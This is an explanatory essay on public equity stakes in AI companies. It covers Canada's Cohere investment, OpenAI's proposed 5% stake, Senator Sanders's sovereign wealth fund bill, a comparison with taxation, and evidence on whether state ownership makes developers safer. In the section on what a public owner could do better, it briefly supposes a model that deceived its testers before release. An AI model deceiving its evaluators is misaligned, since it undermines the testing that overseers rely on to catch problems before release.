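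In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to put $400 million into MP Materials, which mines rare earths, metals used in strong magnets. It received preferred shares and a warrant, together amounting to about 15% of the company. The department also guaranteed MP a price of $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years. If the market price is $60, taxpayers make up the other $50. The guarantee raises the value of the government's shares, so a rise in the share price doesn't show that taxpayers have made money overall.

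In 2026 the Commerce Department announced deals with nine quantum computing companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, includes IBM and GlobalFoundries among the government's quantum holdings. Jonathan Hillman, who tracks the deals for the Council on Foreign Relations, defends them as insurance against a rival country learning to break today's encryption first. He thinks the government should take stakes only in industries that are strategically important and that private investors are not funding enough. Mallaby doubted that quantum computing is short of private money, since Google's parent company alone spends almost $1 billion a year on it.

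A stake in a frontier AI developer is much harder to justify by the same tests. The industry is important, but it has attracted more private money than almost any other. Hillman has described the idea of a stake in OpenAI as political insurance rather than industrial policy.

### Canada buys into a developer

On 29 October 2026, Canada announced an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, which builds large AI models and sells them to businesses and governments. The round valued Cohere at nearly C$36 billion including the new money, according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*. The government hasn't disclosed the size of its stake, but at that valuation the full C$1.6 billion would buy about 4.4%.

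The government will pay in stages as Cohere meets milestones. Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* lists the company's commitments: at least 1,000 technical jobs, C$1.7 billion for computing infrastructure by 2030, a headquarters in Canada, and continued work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. A grant could have carried the same conditions. The shares also give the government a chance of profit and, in the words of Canada's AI minister, "a seat at the table". Around 4% of the votes would give it only modest influence, unless the contract grants more.

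Outsiders can't check because the terms are secret. BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the "poster child" for government investment* reported that some critics of the deal complained about this secrecy, and others asked whether the government should be choosing winners at all. The government plans more such investments, including through a C$25 billion sovereign wealth fund.

### OpenAI's fund and its 5%

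In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a *public wealth fund*, a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or public purposes. The fund would hold a broad mix of assets, including shares in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to every citizen, according to the proposal as quoted by Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. The paper left governments and AI companies to work out where the money would come from. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

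Sam Altman had suggested an answer elsewhere, a yearly tax of 2.5% of market value on companies above a certain size, paid in shares. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own about 7% of each company after three years, 22% after ten and more than half in the 28th year.

The offer the Financial Times reported in July was much smaller. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, OpenAI had discussed giving the government a one-time 5% stake, and Altman wanted every leading American developer to do the same. The shares would go into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be almost entirely a stake in AI, whereas much of the value of a 5% stake in Google would come from advertising.

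A 5% stake in OpenAI is worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation of its March funding round, and would be worth $62.5 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Divided among about 340 million Americans, that would be a one-time payment of $125 each at the lower valuation or $184 at the higher one. A fund that kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value each year would send each person $6 to $9 a year.

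Mallaby calculated the value of a much larger stake, 5% of the 12 biggest American companies with some connection to AI, including Apple. It came to a little under $20,000 for each citizen under 18, or roughly $4,000 per person if everyone had a share. He thought even the larger sum was far too small to make up for a damaged career.

Since the money is so modest, many observers looked for another motive. Investors told Axios that the offer seemed like a "PR stunt" or a "political move" to win the administration's favour. The talks became public six days after OpenAI delayed the full launch of a model at the government's request. Mallaby suspects that Altman wants to show future shareholders that the government will steer contracts to OpenAI. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, written for long-term investors, adds that a public stake could help validate the company's high valuation.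 Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, thinks companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. None of this proves that the offer is insincere, since a company can want to share its gains and also want something in return.

### Senator Sanders's bill

Bernie Sanders described the plan in a Senate speech on 1 June 2026 and introduced it on 18 June as S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Senate sent the bill to the Finance Committee the same day. In August it still had one sponsor and Congress had taken no further action on it, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

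The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would tax any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI chips, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. That training threshold is a tenth of the one California uses to define a frontier model, and the tax would cover far more companies than the frontier developers. Each company would issue new shares until the government owned half of it. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to separate it from the business covered by the tax, which is very little time to split up a company like Google.

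The state would receive shares of every class in proportion, so a founder whose special shares carry 60% of the votes would drop to 30%. With exactly half of the votes, the state could block any proposal that needs a majority, but it could not pass one that every other shareholder opposed. In practice some shareholders never vote, so the state would usually win.

A seven-member commission would cast the votes and choose as many directors as the shares allowed. The president would appoint its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and no more than four members could come from one party. The state's directors could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment ahead of the company's profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

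One clause has received less attention than the 50% and might matter as much. Whenever a company later issued shares, to investors or as pay for its staff, it would have to give the state an equal number. Suppose that after the tax a company is worth $100 billion, half of it in private hands. It sells $10 billion of shares to new investors to build a data centre worth exactly that much:

| | Before | After |
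|---|---|---|
| Whole company | $100 billion | $110 billion |
| State | $50 billion | $55 billion |
| New investors | – | $10 billion |
| Earlier private owners | $50 billion | $45 billion |

The earlier owners lose $5 billion even though the investment was worth what it cost. They would break even only if the $10 billion created $20 billion of value. The company could avoid the problem by borrowing, since the clause applies only to shares, but a developer with large losses and heavy debts is more likely to fail.

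The $200 million threshold also creates a cliff. A company worth $4 billion with sales of $199 million pays nothing, but its owners would lose half of the company if sales rose by another $2 million. They would have good reason to stop growing the company, sell it early or move it abroad. Critics in The Center Square predicted that AI companies would move offshore. Under the bill, a company that moves would still be treated as American if its old owners keep most of the shares or it is still run mainly from the United States, but founders could still start companies in another country.

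### The thousand-dollar dividend

Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion, and the bill would let Congress spend 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion. Paying $1,000 to 340 million people would cost $340 billion, about 4.9% of the fund. That would leave only $10 billion for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions.

Finding the cash is harder. Under the bill, no payment may require the fund to sell shares. If the fund sold none, it would have to rely on dividends, and because it would own half of each company, the companies would need to pay out $700 billion a year in total. Many AI companies pay no dividends. The fund could still choose to sell shares, but if it sold 5% of them every year, its stake in each company would fall from half to about 30% after ten years, weakening its power to block decisions.

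According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, if AI companies lose value, they will bear the losses and the government won't. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but if the fund fell by half, so would the payments, and people who had come to rely on $1,000 a year would get $500. Alaska's dividend, according to the bill, fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Alaska's fund is spread across many kinds of investment, whereas this one would hold only AI companies, at least at first.

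### The arguments for and against

Sanders argues that AI companies built their products from humanity's collective work, so the public deserves a share of the value and a say in how they use it. In a June 2026 survey, about seven in ten Americans said that AI companies should have to transfer half of their stock to a public fund (Schena, 2026).

Trump likes the money that public stakes in AI companies could bring, but dislikes the idea of forcing companies into public ownership. In June he spoke of the public becoming "a partner with the companies". *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that he answered "I might" when TIME asked him about stakes in the two companies. TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reports that he firmly rejected nationalising the leading developers in the same interview.

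David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, warned that public ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". He mainly fears that the state would use AI to watch citizens, rewrite history and reward approved behaviour. He joked that he could almost support the Sanders plan as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives who had frightened the public with predictions of mass unemployment (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). His warning applies most to stakes that carry votes or board seats, because a fund with neither would give the state little new power over what models output.

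*AI*, from the free-market think tank American Action Forum, focuses on competition. An investor that owns part of every developer gains nothing when one takes customers from another. Suppose the state owns half of each of two rivals, and one cuts its prices. If the cut raises that company's profit by $4 billion and lowers its rival's by $10 billion, its private owners gain $2 billion, customers benefit, and the state loses $3 billion. State directors would be tempted to discourage the price cut. Sanders's bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors, but a general preference for less competition would be hard to detect.

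Some people who share Sanders's aims also criticize his plan. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that taking shares would tie the public interest to corporate profits and that there are better ways to reach the same goals, though it doesn't oppose the idea outright.

### Who has the authority

The Intel deal used money that Congress had already provided for chips. No comparable law covers frontier AI developers, and the government would need legal authority to hold even donated shares. The American Action Forum says that Congress would have to create a fund, name an agency to hold the shares, and set rules for investing, selling and spending the proceeds. Trump's executive order of February 2025 called for a national wealth fund but could not do those things by itself.

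The legal basis for existing stakes is also uncertain. A lawsuit against Intel is based on the claim that the government needs permission from Congress to own part of a listed company. A House bill to renew the Defense Production Act, an old law on military supplies, would create a legal framework for the executive branch's share purchases after the fact.

A compulsory transfer would be harder to defend in court. Sanders calls his tax an excise, meaning a tax on an activity. A court might decide that it is instead a tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population, or a seizure for which the owners are owed compensation. The Hoover Institution calls the proposal's legal and political feasibility uncertain.

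Like the other AI bills, Sanders's will lapse in January 2027. He could then reintroduce it in a friendlier Congress, where Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if everyone is present. Unless many Republicans change their minds, any public stake before 2029 will probably need Trump's agreement.

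Since Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, the government has been able to buy its shares like any other investor. The listing also made a donation of shares more awkward, because directors who gave away 5% would have to explain to thousands of new shareholders what the company got in return. In July, a person familiar with the matter had told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed public ownership with the administration, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

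### What the shares are really worth

A private company's valuation comes from its latest funding round, in which a few investors buy a small part of it. Mallaby argues that OpenAI's last round was less impressive than it looked because, by his analysis, the company had raised only about a third of the $122 billion it announced. A state that accepted shares at the $852 billion valuation and promised citizens a dividend on that basis could disappoint them.

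A public listing gives a more reliable price, but that price can still change quickly. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Fortune reported that they fell below that price within a week and stood about 45% above it by 4 December. A 5% stake would have been worth less than $75 billion and then, shortly afterwards, about $108 billion. Selling the stake would also be difficult, because the government would need a sale nearly as large as the listing itself, which raised about $81 billion and which the Associated Press called the biggest ever.

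Hillman says American officials spend most of their time choosing investments and very little on how to end them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the government owned about 92% of the insurer AIG and 60% of General Motors, and it sold both holdings within about five years. Its clear aim then was to stop the companies from collapsing. A permanent fund has no natural point at which to sell, and every sale could look like a loss of confidence in the company.

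### Bailouts

Lichtenberg reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, including $14 billion in 2026. He calls a public stake in companies with such losses "a bailout in a blazer". This isn't quite fair if the shares are donated, because the company gets no money for them. The danger of a bailout comes later, if the company runs short of money when the public already owns part of it.

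Saving the public's shares would seldom be a good financial reason to rescue an AI company. Suppose a failing developer needs $20 billion and would be worth $15 billion afterwards. Private investors would refuse. A state that spent the $20 billion would save a holding worth $7.5 billion if it owned half of the company, or $0.75 billion if it owned 5%. The main pressure for a rescue would be political, because millions of voters might be expecting a dividend and ministers would not want to announce that the public's shares were worthless.

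Sanders's bill forbids using the fund to rescue an AI company, but a later Congress could still pay for a rescue from ordinary taxes. Kalash would have the terms of any public stake rule out automatic rescue, exemption from bankruptcy law, and public contracts meant to keep a failing company in business. He would also require the company to deposit its safety documentation and essential technical material with a third party, so that public services could continue if the company failed. That requirement would be valuable even without a public stake.

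### Foreign customers

Government ownership can reassure an AI company's customers at home but worry those abroad. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, justified the Cohere investment by saying that his country would not let people it doesn't know or trust decide the future of AI, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026). A hospital in France or a bank in Japan might have similar doubts about a model from a company that the US government partly owned, even if the government held only non-voting shares.

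The United States has shown, however, that it can control an AI company without owning shares. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide for most of the month. That already gives foreign buyers a reason to worry about American control. A passive 5% stake would probably add little to that worry, but board seats or a golden share would add more.

### Whether a tax would raise the same money

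Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, responded to the reports about OpenAI's offer by writing "JUST. TAX. THEM." In purely financial terms, he has a point, because a tax on profits already works much like a share without votes. The federal corporate tax takes 21% of a company's taxable profit. That leaves shareholders $79 of each $100, of which a 5% owner's share is $3.95. Raising the tax rate from 21% to about 25% would bring the government the same long-run income as owning 5%. Sanders's 50% stake corresponds to a tax rate of about 60%.

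| | Shares | Tax on profits |
|---|---|---|
| First income | As soon as the state sells some | Once the company makes taxable profits |
| Companies covered | Those that give or sell shares, or that a law compels | Every profitable company, including later entrants |
| If the company fails | The holding becomes worthless | The tax brings in nothing |
| If profits move abroad | The state keeps its part of the worldwide value | The tax may miss some of them |
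| Control | Possible, through votes and board seats | None |
| How a later government could undo it | Sell the shares | Cut the rate |

The best argument for owning shares in AI companies rather than only taxing their profits is timing. A developer that loses money pays no tax on profits for years, and can usually set its past losses against later profits. Shares let the public benefit from profits that investors expect but the company hasn't yet made. If those profits never arrive, a state that sold its shares early would do better than one that waited to tax the profits.

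Unlike an equity stake, a tax can cover companies nobody has heard of yet. If a new developer overtakes OpenAI in 2030, a public fund with 5% of OpenAI loses money as OpenAI's customers leave, while a government with a general tax collects revenue from the newcomer. Governments could also tax the use of AI, for example by charging for each token a model processes. That would raise money even from unprofitable companies, but customers would pay part of the tax through higher prices.

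The Alaska Permanent Fund, the model that both Altman and Sanders use, is funded by something closer to a tax than a shareholding. Alaska charges oil companies royalties on the oil they extract, rather than taking half of the companies, and the fund invests its part of that revenue in a wide range of assets. A government could similarly tax AI companies and use the proceeds to buy shares across the whole economy. Citizens would still have a stake in the growth that AI brings, and their dividend would not depend on whether today's leading developers stay ahead.

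## Whether a public owner makes a company safer

Whether state ownership would make an AI company safer depends on whether the state controls the company's decisions and on which losses it takes into account.

### One decision and four kinds of owner

Suppose developer A can release its next model early by skipping a round of safety tests. This would earn A $10 billion, of which $8 billion would come from developer B's customers. It would also add $5 billion of expected harm to people outside both companies.

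| Who decides for A | What the owner counts | Result | Does A speed up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private owners | A's profit | +$10 billion | Yes |
| Private owners, with a passive public stake of 5% in both companies | 95% of A's profit | +$9.5 billion | Yes |
| One owner of both companies who seeks only profit | A's gain minus B's loss | +$2 billion | Yes |
| One owner of both companies who also counts the harm | A's gain minus B's loss and the harm | −$3 billion | No |

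With the passive stake, the public's shares gain $0.1 billion while other people bear $5 billion of harm. Nobody consults the public fund, and it would have a small financial reason to approve if asked.

Owning both companies weakens the motive to race. A fine of slightly more than $2 billion would deter a profit-seeking owner of both, while it would take more than $10 billion to deter A's private owners. But without a fine, an owner who doesn't care about the harm won't prevent it, even with complete control of the industry.

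### Investors who own rival companies

Many investors already own shares in competing companies, an arrangement economists call common ownership. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, reports that any two competing American firms have a more than 90% chance of sharing an investor that owns at least 5% of each. Critics mainly worry that such investors discourage competition. The legal scholar Madison Condon argues in *Externalities and the Common Owner* that these investors also have a reason to limit climate change, because it would damage other companies in their portfolios.

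The same reasoning could apply to AI. If more than $2 billion of the $5 billion of harm fell on companies in the common owner's portfolio, the owner would lose money from the speed-up and should oppose it. Losses that large are plausible for an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down banks and factories, but much less so for fake sexual images of a private person, which cost the owner's other companies almost nothing.

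Some evidence suggests that common owners behave this way. Ye examined releases of toxic chemicals from American industrial plants between 1987 and 2019. Plants that shared large institutional investors with nearby firms released less than other plants of the same parent company. Mergers between financial institutions can create common owners for reasons unrelated to pollution, and Ye's analysis of such mergers suggests that common ownership caused the reduction. Mutual funds with more invested near a plant were also more likely to vote for environmental proposals at its parent company.

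The size of a shareholder's stake can also affect whether they support safety measures. Kwok, Spiro and van Benthem (2025), in *Firm Ownership and Pollution*, start from the fact that shareholders pay for a cleaner company in proportion to their shares, but benefit from it as ordinary residents. Suppose a safety measure costs an AI developer $3.4 billion and spares 340 million Americans $20 of harm each, or $6.8 billion in total. An investor with 1% of the shares would pay $34 million for a personal benefit of $20, and would vote against it. If every American owned an equal share of the company, each would pay $10 for a benefit of $20 and vote in favour.

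This seems to support a fund that belongs equally to all citizens. But fund managers told to maximise returns will vote like the investor with 1%, even though the citizens they represent would want the opposite. A small fund would also rarely change the outcome, because in the model a company adopts a measure only if owners with more than half of the votes support it. Kwok and colleagues show that moving shares from a large owner to someone who had none never increases pollution, but reduces it only if the move changes which side has the majority.

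### Sharing the winner's profits

In 2020 O'Keefe and five colleagues proposed a *Windfall Clause*, a promise by AI developers to donate a large share of any extremely high profits to good causes. They mainly wanted to spread the benefits of AI. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added the clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues to study whether it would also make developers more careful.

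Besides a developer's enmity towards its rivals, *e*, Bova and colleagues include *d*, which measures on the same scale, from 0 (no worse than winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster), how bad the developer considers it for the prize to go to good causes. If the winner has promised a share *τ* of the prize, the developers behave as if their enmity were

*e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ × d)*

When developers know each other's capabilities, the leader's chance of avoiding a disaster is its lead divided by this number, up to a maximum of 1. Take two developers with a lead of 0.2 between them, *e* of 0.5 and *d* of 0.2. On a scale where winning safely and keeping the whole prize is worth 1, the formulas give:

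| Share promised | Enmity after the promise | Chance of disaster | Value to the leader | Value to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| About 65% | 0.20 | 0% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The leader is better off after promising to give away two-thirds of the prize, because it no longer has to take a 60% risk of losing everything to stay ahead. Bova and colleagues find that developers have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous, for example because it has more competitors.

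The result holds only if every developer signs, the race has a single winner, and a disaster costs all the developers everything they could have gained. The developers must also trust the winner to pay, although a company with transformative AI might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. A leader so far ahead that it would be fully safe anyway has no reason to sign.

A government could help meet some of these conditions by taking the same stake in every developer under its authority. Those companies would all have to take part, and the state would own its share before anyone won. Foreign developers would still be outside the arrangement.

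Sharing the prize helps only if developers would rather see it go to the public than see a disaster, and public ownership can't give them that preference. If a developer cares only about its own money, *d* is 1 and the formula returns the original *e*, however much the winner has to share. For a disaster that would kill the developer's owners too, *d* is surely below 1 for most of them. But in the decision about skipping tests, the harm falls on outsiders, so the model doesn't apply. If the state took a non-voting half stake in both companies, A's private owners would still gain $5 billion by speeding up.

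### How publicly owned companies behave

No state has owned a large part of a frontier developer long enough for anyone to study the effect. The closest evidence comes from pollution, mining and nuclear power.

In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private US facilities that do the same job. They used records on about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and nearly 4,300 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. They controlled for size, past violations, local incomes and the state where each facility operated.

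| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Power plant or hospital breaks any clean-air rule | 9% more likely |
| Power plant or hospital is a high-priority violator | 20% more likely |
| Water utility breaks health rules | 14% more violations |
| Water utility fails to test or report properly | 29% more violations |
| Regulator fines a clean-air violator | 20% less likely |
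| Regulator punishes a clean-air violator in any way | 1% less likely, statistically uncertain |
| Regulator takes formal action against a water utility | 3% less likely, statistically uncertain |

Both clean-air differences are only about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included other kinds of facility, the gaps in clean-air violations were no longer statistically reliable.

Their explanation is mostly political. A public utility that needs new equipment may have to persuade elected officials to raise prices, while a private one can pass on the cost more easily. A fine on a public utility falls on the people the regulator is supposed to protect, and the regulator can't realistically close the utility. Public bodies also have allies in government. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that broke environmental law, then got Congress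 to exempt the dam. A state-owned AI developer could ask for similar treatment on national security grounds.

According to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned that privatisation could reduce accountability and did not regard the findings as a simple case for it. He suggested giving public agencies more help and stronger incentives to comply.

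*Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement* (Hsu, Liang and Matos, 2021), however, found better environmental performance among state-owned listed companies. The study followed 3,902 firms in 44 countries from 2004 to 2017, and generally counted a firm as state-owned if a government controlled at least 25% of the votes. These firms scored 3.3 points higher than others on a 100-point environmental scale, after allowing for size, profitability, country and industry. They also emitted less carbon dioxide relative to their assets.

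To test whether governments had simply kept their shares in cleaner companies, Hsu and colleagues looked at events that made environmental dangers more obvious. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster in 2011, state-owned firms, especially utilities, improved their scores more than other firms did. This makes it more likely that ownership had an effect, though the scores rely partly on companies' own reports, and a firm can improve them by reporting more.

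The two studies can both be right, because they measured different things. Konisky and Teodoro measured whether facilities obeyed the law, and most of the public ones belonged to local governments. Hsu and colleagues measured broader environmental efforts by companies that also had private shareholders. They found the largest effect where environmental regulation was weak, which is encouraging for AI, since its regulation is still limited. But shares held by sovereign wealth funds had no effect, perhaps because these funds are run more for returns. A passive fund with 5% of each AI developer would resemble those funds much more than it would resemble a government with a quarter of the votes.

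Political conditions matter as well. Liang and Langbein found that Chinese provinces in which state-owned firms were more dominant emitted less sulphur dioxide, but the effect was significant only in provinces with few corruption investigations. A province may have few investigations because it has little corruption or because it makes little effort to find it.

Accident records are more relevant to AI. In China, large state-owned coal mines had lower accident rates than small local mines between 1990 and 2010, according to *Application of Gray Markov SCGM(1,1)c Model to Prediction of Accidents Deaths*. But the state-owned mines were also bigger, more mechanised and better managed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of ownership.

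The government was also partly to blame for the poor record of private mines. It let private owners into the industry without secure property rights, and in 1998, when there was too much coal, it decided to close many small mines. Owners who might lose their mines at any time were unwilling to pay for safety equipment, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Safety Challenges in China’s Coal Mining Industry*. AI developers that expected the state to take half of their shares might likewise cut spending that takes years to pay off, including some safety research.

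China's coal mines have become much safer since 2003. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, credits economic development and changes in the labour market, but considers the state's commitment and policies central to how quickly safety improved. This shows that a determined government can make a dangerous industry safer, but not that it has to own the industry to do so.

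American nuclear power is a test of whether profit makes owners careless. After the United States restructured its electricity markets, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at these reactors with changes at the others and found that safety improved after the sales. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, a later analysis of emergency shutdowns, found a much smaller effect, which became statistically insignificant without data from 2008 and 2009.

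The sales changed how owners earned money more than they moved reactors from public to private ownership, so they are weak evidence about state owners. Still, neither analysis found that stronger profit motives made the reactors more dangerous. One likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while shut down, so its owner gains from preventing problems. An AI developer that skips tests, by contrast, may earn more for years before anything goes wrong.

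### When the regulator is also a shareholder

Quartz reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren worries a government with shares in OpenAI or Anthropic would have a strong incentive to go easy on safety regulation.

Suppose a new safety rule would reduce a developer's value by $40 billion and prevent $60 billion of expected harm. A government that counted both would adopt the rule whether or not it owned shares. But the prevented harm would not appear in anyone's accounts, while the public's fund would immediately report a loss of $2 billion if it owned 5% of the company, or $20 billion if it owned 50%.

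Governments already have a conflict of this kind because they tax profits. If a safety rule reduces a profitable American company's taxable profit by $1 billion, the federal government loses $210 million in corporate tax. If the government also owned 5% of the company, it would lose about $250 million in total, and with 50% it would lose $605 million. A small stake therefore adds only modestly to the financial conflict, at least once a developer makes taxable profits, while a half share nearly triples it.

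The government's political conflict of interest may grow faster than its financial one. Voters rarely notice when a rule slightly reduces corporate tax revenue, but they would notice a smaller annual dividend from a public AI fund, and the company could remind them that the rule caused it.

### A state that wants speed

A public owner might take the harm from AI into account and still choose to develop it faster, because governments compete with each other too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that countries may have to choose between advancing their own AI and adopting safety measures that slow it down, particularly if they think other countries are not taking similar measures.

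When President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord in September 2026, he said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and added that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS. A government that believes this could use its shareholder votes to push a cautious developer to move faster.

The decision about skipping tests comes out differently if a state with full control of A changes what it counts:

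| What the state counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies' profits and all the harm | 10 − 8 − 5 | −$3 billion |
| The same, plus $4 billion for a lead over a rival country | 10 − 8 − 5 + 4 | +$1 billion |
| A's profit and all the harm, because B is foreign | 10 − 5 | +$5 billion |
| Both companies' profits, but only the fifth of the harm that falls on its own residents | 10 − 8 − 1 | +$1 billion |

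The state holds back only in the first case. If American and Chinese developers are each other's main rivals, public ownership in both countries might not slow the race, because governments could push the companies on in place of investors. An agreement between the two governments would change that. State ownership might make such an agreement easier to carry out, since each government could give its companies direct orders, but it wouldn't give either government a reason to sign.

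### What a public owner could do better

A public owner can wait longer for a return. Suppose $1 billion of extra testing now would prevent an accident that would cost a developer $2 billion in ten years. An investor who requires a return of 10% a year values that saving at about $0.77 billion today, so would not fund the tests. A state that can borrow at 4% values it at about $1.35 billion and would fund them. Hsu and colleagues also suggest that managers of state-owned firms can plan further ahead because they face less pressure for quick profits.

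Politicians facing an election may be less patient, so a state is more likely to wait if its fund's managers serve long terms and the fund has not promised to pay a fixed dividend.

Ownership can also give the state information. A director who represents the public might learn, months before the company told anyone else, that a model had deceived its testers, and could ask for further tests before its release. The director would need enough technical knowledge to recognise the problem. Executives may also tell the board less if they expect everything to reach the regulator.

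Finally, the state pays for some of the harm through hospital care, emergency services and lost tax revenue. If these costs exceeded $2 billion of the $5 billion in the example, a state that owned both companies would hold back even if it cared only about its budget. A state without shares would face the same costs and have the same motive to prevent accidents, so ownership mainly gives the state another way to act on that motive.

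### Designs for reducing the conflicts

Kalash's proposal for a separate fund with capped or suspended votes would limit political interference. But a fund with no votes also has no power over safety, so company A would still skip its tests.

The fund could reduce the state's financial conflict of interest by investing widely outside AI. Norway's oil fund manages over $2 trillion and invests in thousands of companies around the world, according to Zuckerman. A safety rule that cost a fund of that size $2 billion would reduce its value by 0.1%. The same $2 billion loss would take nearly 5% from a fund that held only a 5% stake in an $850 billion developer. However, citizens would gain less from a diversified fund if the AI companies did extremely well.

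The citizens who own the fund could also vote its shares themselves. In Kwok and colleagues' model, people with equal shares in a company want what is best for society as a whole. In practice, most citizens would probably not vote, and few could judge a technical question about testing. They could instead elect trustees and instruct them to weigh harm against returns, but this would bring back some of the politics that an independent fund is supposed to avoid.

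Another safeguard is to separate the owner from the regulator. A fund could hold the shares while an agency with its own budget wrote and enforced the safety rules. The law could protect the agency's independence by giving its head a fixed term and forbidding its staff to take instructions from the fund. The agency would then lose the inside information that comes with ownership, unless companies had to report safety problems to it directly.

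Separating the owner from the regulator may not be enough. In Konisky and Teodoro's data, federal and state agencies enforced the Clean Air Act, while local governments owned about two-thirds of the public power plants and hospitals. Regulators were still less likely to fine public facilities than private ones. Legislatures must also manage the public budget, so lawmakers who rely on AI dividends might weaken the regulator's powers.

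A state that wants influence over safety without running the company could hold a golden share that lets it veto only a few decisions, such as releasing a model that has failed an agreed test or removing safeguards from one already in use. It would give up any say over research spending and ordinary business. The share's terms would need to define safety decisions precisely, or officials could use the veto to demand jobs or political favours. An independent technical agency could hold the veto and publish its reasons for each decision to use or waive it.

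Such an agency might be too cautious. In Kwok and colleagues' model, people who own no shares support harm reduction even when it costs far more than it is worth, because they pay nothing for it. An agency held responsible only for accidents would have a similar reason to block a release that would bring $50 billion in benefits and $5 billion in harm. Its legal mandate could require it to weigh benefits as well as harms.

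A veto at one company also does not bind its rivals. If the state stopped A from skipping its tests, B could skip its own, take A's customers and cause the same $5 billion of harm. The state would therefore need the same veto at every developer, including companies founded later. A law requiring all developers to pass the tests before release could achieve this without the state owning any shares.
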